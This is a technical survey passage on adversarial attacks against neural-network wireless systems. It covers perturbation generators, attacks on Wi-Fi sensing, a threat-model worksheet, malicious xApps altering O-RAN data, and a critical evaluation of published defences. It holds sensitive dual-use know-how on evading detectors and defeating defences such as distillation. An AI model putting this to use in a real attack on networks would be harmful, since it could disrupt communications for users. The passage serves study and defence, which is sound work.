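A receiver that learns a fixed universal perturbation can subtract it. Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, trained a neural network G to generate a new universal perturbation from each random input z. The training looks for the G that maximizes

E_z [Σ L(f(y + G(z)), f(y))]

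The sum runs over the training signals y, f is the network under attack, and E_z is the average over z. In training, the researchers also rotated each perturbation by a random angle to allow for an unknown channel phase.

In tests on VT-CNN2 at an SNR of 10 dB, the generator did no better than a single universal perturbation when the receiver had no defence. The receiver then used a defence that estimates the perturbation from 10,000 known pilot signals and subtracts the average. Against it, the single perturbation lowered accuracy only from 69% to 67%, while the generator lowered it to 23%.

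The comparison is not entirely fair because the defender used a different method against the generator. The defender trained a generator of its own and subtracted one of that generator's outputs. Bahramali and colleagues found that this defence worsened the classifier's performance, so it may account for part of the fall to 23%.

The pilot method also has limits. A receiver that doesn't know the modulation scheme usually has no known pilots to compare with, and averaging works only if the perturbation keeps arriving with roughly the same phase.

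Generating many perturbations helps an attacker only if they differ. In tests on a communication system built from neural networks, the generator's outputs were at first so alike that subtracting their average cancelled the attack. Bahramali and colleagues restored the attack's effect by training the generator to make successive outputs different.

They also trained the generator to make its output resemble Gaussian noise. This lowered a detector's F1 score from 0.99 to 0.61, where 0.5 corresponds to guessing, and weakened the attack only slightly. Lowering the score further, to 0.53, weakened the attack much more.

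Adversarial training, in which the defender adds perturbed examples to the training data, prevented most of the effect of a single perturbation but not most of the generator's effect. At a PSR of −6 dB, the generator still raised the block error rate of the neural communication system by four orders of magnitude.

Bahramali and colleagues designed the generator on a substitute network for their black-box tests. The attack was slightly weaker than the white-box version on all three types of system they studied. The white-box attack already used universal perturbations, as in the 2018 work, so the small difference comes only from not knowing the model.

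### White-box, transfer and universal attacks compared

In their 2025 evaluation of Wi-Fi sensing, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested all three attacks on the same five architectures. They tested universal perturbations only at a PSR of −10 dB, so the table uses that level throughout. NTU-Fi contains laboratory recordings, and CSI-Bench contains recordings from everyday environments with 16 types of device. Each figure is an average over architectures and over attacks with and without physical constraints.

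| Attack success at a PSR of −10 dB | Activity, NTU-Fi | Activity, CSI-Bench | Identity, NTU-Fi | Identity, CSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 58.9% | 59.2% | 11.4% | 1.4% |
| Transfer | 7.7% | 13.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Universal | 44.7% | 46.4% | 0.4% | 5.5% |

For activity recognition, the transfer attack kept 13% of the white-box success rate on NTU-Fi and 22% on CSI-Bench, while the universal attack kept 76% and 78%. These figures are averages across models, and results varied widely between models, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points.

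Gopalakrishnan and Hailes call the universal attack black-box, but their formula for it uses the gradient of the model under attack, and their background section lists universal perturbations as white-box. The universal attacker knows the model but not the signal, the reverse of the transfer attacker. In this study, not knowing the model handicapped the attacker much more than not knowing the signal. They didn't test a universal perturbation designed on a surrogate model, so the results don't show how well an attacker who knew neither would do.

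The transfer attack may be weak partly because its search ran for 30 steps, while the white-box attack ran for 100 steps from five random starting points.

Physical constraints reduced the success of all three attacks on activity recognition:

| Attack | NTU-Fi, without and with constraints | CSI-Bench, without and with constraints |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | 53.5% and 27.1% | 75.4% and 19.3% |
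| Transfer | 8.8% and 3.5% | 14.4% and 5.0% |
| Universal | 59.1% and 30.3% | 72.3% and 20.5% |

The white-box and transfer figures here average four PSRs from −40 to −5 dB, so only the change within each row is comparable. The constraints reduced white-box and universal success by about half on NTU-Fi and by about three quarters on CSI-Bench. They reduced transfer success, which was already low, by about 60%.

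The constraints also slow the attack. For a recurrent network on CSI-Bench, they increased the time to calculate a tailored perturbation from 11.5 to 47.3 milliseconds. A 5 GHz Wi-Fi channel can change within about 20 milliseconds when people move, so the perturbation could be out of date before the attacker sends it. An attacker can instead prepare a universal perturbation in advance.

On the identity task in CSI-Bench, the universal attack outperformed the white-box attack, 5.5% to 1.4%. An attacker with full knowledge could always send the universal perturbation, so the white-box figure can't be a true worst case. Some of the difference may also come from the power limits, because the universal attack's limit depends on the average signal in the dataset, which lets it exceed a PSR of −10 dB on weak signals.

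Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that identification is much harder to attack than activity recognition. But they used targeted attacks for identification and non-targeted ones for activities, so the difference could come from the attack goal as well as the task. Sahay and colleagues tested only non-targeted attacks because earlier work had observed that a targeted perturbation rarely produces its chosen label on another model. The near-zero transfer rates for identification fit that observation.

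## Write the threat model and test a robustness claim against it

A threat model for a radio classifier fits on one page. The form below covers attack type, goal and attacker knowledge, and adds the means of access, the power limit and the measure of success.

In the example, a monitor watches a band whose licensed users transmit QPSK. An unauthorised transmitter uses 16QAM, and an accomplice with a second transmitter wants the monitor to classify the 16QAM signal as QPSK.

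| Entry | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System and task | the model, its input and the use of its label | a network labels windows of 128 I/Q samples with one of 11 schemes; the monitor raises an alarm if at least 10 of 100 windows get a label other than QPSK |
| Attack type | exploratory, evasion, causative or Trojan, for each step | evasion |
| Goal | which signals should go wrong, and as what | the 16QAM transmitter's signals, as QPSK |
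| Knowledge: architecture and weights | exact, partial or none | exact |
| Knowledge: training data | exact, partial or none | exact |
| Knowledge: input features | exact, partial or none | exact |
| Knowledge: current signal | exact, partial or none | partial: other 16QAM signals |
| Knowledge: channel to the receiver | exact, partial or none | partial: statistics only |
| Knowledge: timing | exact, partial or none | none |
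| Means of access | what the attacker can change and observe | adds a signal over the air; can't see the labels |
| Power limit at the receiver | PSR and SNR | PSR up to −10 dB at an SNR of 10 dB, so a PNR up to 0 dB |
| Measure of success | the error and the harm it causes | share of windows labelled QPSK; whether the alarm sounds |

In the wireless scheme this is a targeted gray-box evasion attack.

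The alarm rule determines what the attack has to achieve. If the network labels 85 of 100 windows as QPSK, the other 15 set off the alarm, so an attack with an 85% success rate fails. An attack that makes the network label every window as 64QAM has a 100% non-targeted success rate and also fails.

Changing one entry at a time shows which ones matter most:

| Entry changed | New value | How the threat changes |
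|---|---|---|
| System and task | the alarm responds only to the label 16QAM | any wrong label will do, which may take much less power |
| Attack type | Trojan | the attacker also needs access to the training data, and a test on clean signals may miss the attack |
| Architecture and weights | none | the attacker needs a surrogate, and loses part of the effect if its gradient differs |
| Current signal | exact | the attacker can tailor the perturbation; this is realistic here because the two transmitters can agree on the data in advance |
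| Channel | exact | the perturbation can arrive with the right phase, but a monitor that never transmits is hard to measure |
| Means of access | the 16QAM transmitter perturbs its own signal | the perturbation stays aligned with the signal, but the intended receiver must still be able to decode it |
| Means of access | software that can overwrite stored samples | the radio channel and the power limit no longer matter |
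| Power limit | PSR of −10 dB at an SNR of 20 dB | the PNR rises to 10 dB, so the perturbation is easier to notice |

### Where type, goal and knowledge fall short

For a purely exploratory attack, the goal entry should name the information the attacker wants, such as the model's weights or the times at which a radio will transmit. The attack succeeds to the extent that this information is accurate. The distinction between targeted and non-targeted attacks does not apply, because an eavesdropper who trains a surrogate changes no input and has no wrong label to choose.

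A Trojan attack needs two copies of the form, one for training and one for operation. The person who plants the trigger may know the training data but nothing about the receiver's location, while the person who uses it may know only the trigger and the channel.

The attacker's goal and knowledge also don't specify how the attacker reaches the input. NIST's list of capabilities nearly covers this with control of test inputs, but that category doesn't distinguish a transmitter, which can only add to a signal, from software inside the network, which can replace it.

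### Malicious software inside an open radio access network

An open radio access network (O-RAN) has controllers that collect measurements from base stations and run applications from several vendors. Applications called xApps run on the near-real-time controller, which makes decisions within 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and those called rApps run on a slower controller. The xApps share a database, so a malicious xApp with write access can change a measurement before another xApp reads it.

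| | Distant transmitter | Malicious xApp |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the input | adds to the signal | overwrites stored values |
| Knowledge of the victim's decisions | inferred from transmissions | often readable in the controller |
| Channel and phase | must be right, or the attack loses power | irrelevant |
| Timing | must match the signal | must change the data before the victim reads them |
| Main limit | received power | permissions, and whether the false values look plausible |

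In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (2024), Chiejina, Kim and colleagues tested such an attack on a cellular network built from software radios. The victim was an xApp that detects jamming. When it finds a jammer, the base station adapts its modulation and coding to the conditions; otherwise, the base station uses the fastest setting. The attacker knew the victim's model completely and used a malicious xApp to alter the victim's data so that the victim would report no jamming.

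One version of the victim classified spectrograms, images of signal strength by time and frequency. Another used four performance measurements, including the error rate and the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio. When the attacker could change each value by up to 0.1, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% on spectrograms and from 97.9% to 3.7% on the measurements.

The 0% accuracy doesn't fit the stated goal. An attacker who always wants the output to be "no jamming" leaves the label correct when there is no jammer. Half of the spectrograms in the dataset had no jammer, so accuracy on a similar mix could not fall much below 50%. The 0% must come from testing only jammed signals or from an attack that reversed both labels.

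Chiejina and colleagues also measured the harm to communication by sending data for 90 seconds without a jammer and 90 seconds with one. Under attack, throughput fell and the share of blocks with errors rose. The one-step attack did slightly more damage than the five-step attack, which they attribute to the five-step attack taking longer to alter the newest data. The malicious xApp only stopped the network from responding to the jammer, so an attacker in this threat model needs both the xApp and a transmitter.

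Gajjar and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with an attacker who didn't know the model and relied on a surrogate. The table shows the victim model's accuracy on spectrograms, and ε is the largest change to any spectrogram value. The tailored and universal columns use different ε to make their average changes more comparable.

| Surrogate | Agreement with the victim's labels | Accuracy, tailored perturbation, ε = 0.2 | Accuracy, universal perturbation, ε = 0.5 |
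|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture as the victim | 98.9% | 5.8% | 35.8% |
| DenseNet | 99.6% | 66.2% | 37.3% |
| ResNet | 98.8% | 50.3% | 76.4% |
| MobileNet | 82.8% | 63.6% | 59.8% |
| One layer | 62.3% | 81.0% | 72.0% |

Label agreement with the victim was a poor predictor of how well an attack transferred. ResNet matched nearly all of the victim's decisions, but its universal perturbation did the least damage.

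The universal perturbation had a timing advantage because it is ready in advance. Producing one tailored perturbation took 4 seconds with DenseNet, so the attack would have missed 87.5% of the spectrograms. With MobileNet, it took 1.4 seconds and would have missed 64.5%.

The choice of label also mattered in a second experiment, on an rApp that saves power by switching cells on and off, because switching on an unneeded cell wastes energy while switching off a busy one harms users. With MobileNet as the surrogate and ε = 0.5, the attack caused some error in 90.0% of cases and the error the attacker chose in 68.8%. In an emulated network, switching off two of six capacity cells at a busy time caused a sudden drop in throughput.

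These changes to the data were large. If the values run from 0 to 1, as is usual after scaling, ε = 0.5 allows a change of half the range. Power limits don't apply to changes made in software, so the threat model should instead state which changes would pass a plausibility check on the stored data.

Other attackers reach the data differently:

- Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues (2025), in *Rogue Cell*, describe a malicious cell that falsifies its own performance reports so that the network assigns it more users.
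- *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025) considers an xApp that replaces characters in stored network messages with others that look alike, a change with no equivalent over the air.
- *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026) includes compromised phones that report false measurements.

Researchers disagree about how easily an attacker could get write access. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* describes malicious xApps as cheap to deploy and cites findings that access to shared databases lacks robust controls. Gajjar and colleagues point out that O-RAN's security requirements include certificates, signed software and role-based permissions, but argue that a malicious application could still get in through a compromised supplier or overly broad permissions. Chiejina and colleagues built their own simplified controller and assumed access, so their results show what an xApp can do with write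 permission, not how likely an operator is to grant it. Making the data read-only would block this route no matter how fragile the victim's model was.

Published tests also cover the network unevenly. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) finds that most tests concern controllers and xApps, while the units that process the base station's signals are much less studied. A lack of known attacks on those units is therefore weak evidence that they are safe.

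### How to check a claim about an attack

Five questions help to judge a reported attack over the air:

1. How strong was the perturbation at the receiver, relative to the signal and the noise?
2. Did it do more damage than noise or jamming of equal energy?
3. Did the researchers transmit it or only simulate it?
4. Did it pass through a realistic channel that the attacker had to estimate?
5. Did it harm communication, or only change a label?

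Comparing the perturbation with noise often requires no new experiment. Suppose the signal's power is 1 and the noise and perturbation each have power 0.1. Replacing the perturbation with Gaussian noise of equal power doubles the noise to 0.2, which lowers the SNR from 10 to 7 dB. The baseline is the classifier's accuracy without an attack at 7 dB. Jamming needs a separate comparison because a jammer can concentrate the same energy in a short, critical period, as the 2019 spectrum-sensing simulation showed.

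*Intelligent Disruption* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attack on wireless autoencoders, which use neural networks as both transmitter and receiver. In the simulation, one transmitter serves four receivers, and each of four attackers has 16 antennas and aims at one receiver. The paper calls these "targeted receivers", a third meaning of "targeted". The attackers accept any decoding error, so the attack is non-targeted in the sense used here.

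One neural network sets the attackers' transmit power. A second, the generator, produces the perturbations from the channel and antenna settings. A third network learns to distinguish attacked signals from clean ones, and the generator learns to mislead it.

**Power.** Jiang and colleagues limit each attacker to 10 milliwatts of transmit power and don't give a PSR, but they measure the distance between the clean and attacked signals at the receiver. If both signals contain the same noise, this distance is the amplitude of the attackers' combined perturbation, and its square divided by the signal's energy is the PSR.

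They report that their method had the smallest distance and the highest success rate of the six compared. This is good evidence that it used received power more efficiently than the other five, but weaker evidence for the word "undetectable" in the paper's title, because a real receiver has no clean copy to compare with and they did not test a separate detector.

The power control may even make the attack easier to notice. It maximises each perturbation's power relative to the noise and the leakage from other attackers. When leakage is small, that ratio is the PNR, which Sadeghi and Larsson wanted to keep low. The paper's tests of separate components are consistent with this, since the generator alone stayed closer to the clean signal than the full method did, although it caused fewer errors.

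**Noise and jamming.** All five comparison methods are other adversarial attacks, so the results don't show an advantage over noise or jamming of equal energy. Noise could also meet the paper's definition of success, which requires only that the receiver decode the wrong message and the attacker keep to its power limit. Each message has four bits, so a receiver guessing among the 16 possible messages would be wrong 15 times out of 16. Noise strong enough to drown out the signal would therefore succeed about 94% of the time if it met the power limit. The definition also counts errors that would have happened without an attack.

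**Transmission and channel.** The attack exists only in simulation. The channel model is more detailed than those in many earlier studies and includes fading, distance, moving receivers and correlation between antennas. But the attackers are synchronised with the legitimate system and have an estimate of the channel. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a worst-case analysis with well-informed attackers.

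The channel also changes independently after every symbol, and the attackers would have to know each new value before transmitting. The reported average running times are 0.44 seconds for the power network and 0.57 seconds for the generator. Unless those times cover a large batch of signals, the channel would have changed long before the perturbation was ready.

**Harm.** The paper does well here because the autoencoder's output is the message itself, so a wrong output is a communication failure. A wrong label from a modulation classifier might not cause one.

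### How to check a claim about a defence

Researchers should test a defence against an attacker who knows about it and against attacks not included in its training. They should also report accuracy on both clean and attacked signals.

For example, suppose a defence raises accuracy under attack from 20% to 60% but lowers clean accuracy from 90% to 85%. If a share p of signals is under attack, the defence gains 40p percentage points of overall accuracy on those signals and loses 5(1 − p) on the clean ones. It improves overall accuracy only if p is above 1/9, or about 11%.

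The O-RAN experiments show how much the choice of test matters. Chiejina and colleagues defended their classifiers with distillation, which trains a second network on the softened scores of the first. Dividing the raw scores by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities softens them. With raw scores of 10 and 2, the first class has a probability of 99.97% at T = 1 and 60% at T = 20.

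Distillation restored accuracy under attack to 96% on spectrograms and 98.3% on performance measurements. The second figure is higher than the undefended classifier's 97.9% accuracy without an attack. An attack that appears to have no effect may have been poorly suited to the defended model.

Gajjar and colleagues used a surrogate model to attack distilled versions of the same kinds of classifiers. They overcame the defence by increasing the average change per value by only 0.05. They suggest that distillation weakens the victim's gradients, whereas their attacker takes gradients from the surrogate.

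The two groups also disagree about adversarial training. Chiejina and colleagues found it less effective than distillation, while Gajjar and colleagues found it more effective, with the attacker needing an extra 0.16. The training examples may explain the difference, since Chiejina and colleagues used perturbations of a single size, 0.02, and Gajjar and colleagues used seven sizes from 0.02 to 0.5. Gajjar and colleagues' test also favoured the defender, because the training examples came from the same surrogate that the attacker used. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (2026) warns that adversarial training can overfit to known attacks and leave a model weaker against new ones.

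### Two defences of modulation classifiers from 2025

In *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose removing the parts of a signal that mislead the classifier. A detector first flags attacked signals. The defender then uses Shapley values to find the most harmful of the 128 sample positions in these signals, deletes those positions, and retrains the classifier on the shortened signals.

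A sample's Shapley value is its average effect on the correct class's score when it is added to different subsets of the other samples. Suppose there are two samples, A and B, and the score is 0.1 with neither, 0.5 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.3 with both. Adding B raises the score by 0.1 when A is absent and lowers it by 0.2 when A is present, so B's value is −0.05. The defence might therefore delete B.

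Owfi and colleagues instead train a classifier to adapt quickly. They combine five attack methods with 11 surrogate architectures, which gives 55 pairs, and treat 50 of them as training tasks. In each task, the classifier takes a few training steps on one part of the data:

θ′ = θ − α∇L_support(θ)

They then adjust the starting parameters θ so that the adapted parameters θ′ work well on the other part:

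θ ← θ − β∇L_query(θ′)

α and β are step sizes. After this training on RML2016.10a, the classifier adapts to RML2018.01a, a newer dataset with more difficult channels, using a few labelled signals and many unlabelled ones.

| Check | Dong and colleagues | Owfi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks not used in training | yes, other attack methods | five new pairs of method and surrogate |
| Attacker who knows the defence | no | no |
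| Accuracy on clean signals | no overall figure; detector recognises about 97% as clean | no figure |
| Accuracy under attack | 25 to 51 percentage points above no defence at ε = 0.1 | 60.9% at best |
| Power at the receiver | ε only | no figure |

Dong and colleagues tested their defence on signals with an SNR above 7 dB against FGSM, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner method and the basic iterative method, which is closely related to PGD. Retraining on PGD examples gave the best average accuracy across the four attacks, so the benefit extended beyond PGD.

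The strength of these attacks is unclear without the signal's average power. At ε = 0.1, the PSR is at most −17 dB if that power is 1. If instead the whole 128-sample window has an energy of 1, the PSR can reach 4 dB, so the perturbation can be stronger than the signal.

The held-out attacks that Owfi and colleagues call "unseen" are only partly new. Each method belongs to 11 method-surrogate pairs and only five pairs were held out, so every method appeared in training with at least six surrogates. The test does include a new dataset, which makes it harder in another way.

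The new training method reached 60.9% accuracy after adaptation with ten labelled signals per class. Ordinary adversarial training with the same adaptation reached 48.0%, so the new method added about 13 percentage points. The paper's weakest baseline is an untrained network, which is a poor reference point because its 85.7% error rate is the same as that of random guessing among seven schemes (6/7). Without accuracy on clean signals, readers also cannot tell how many of the remaining errors come from the attack and how many from noise or the new channels.

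Both defences assume that the receiver gets some correctly labelled signals under the same attack as the rest. An attacker who knew this could wait until those signals had arrived before attacking, or use a different perturbation on them to mislead the retraining. Misleading the retraining would be a causative attack, and the defence against evasion would have made it possible. Against Dong and colleagues' method, the attacker could also concentrate the perturbation in the positions that the defence keeps.
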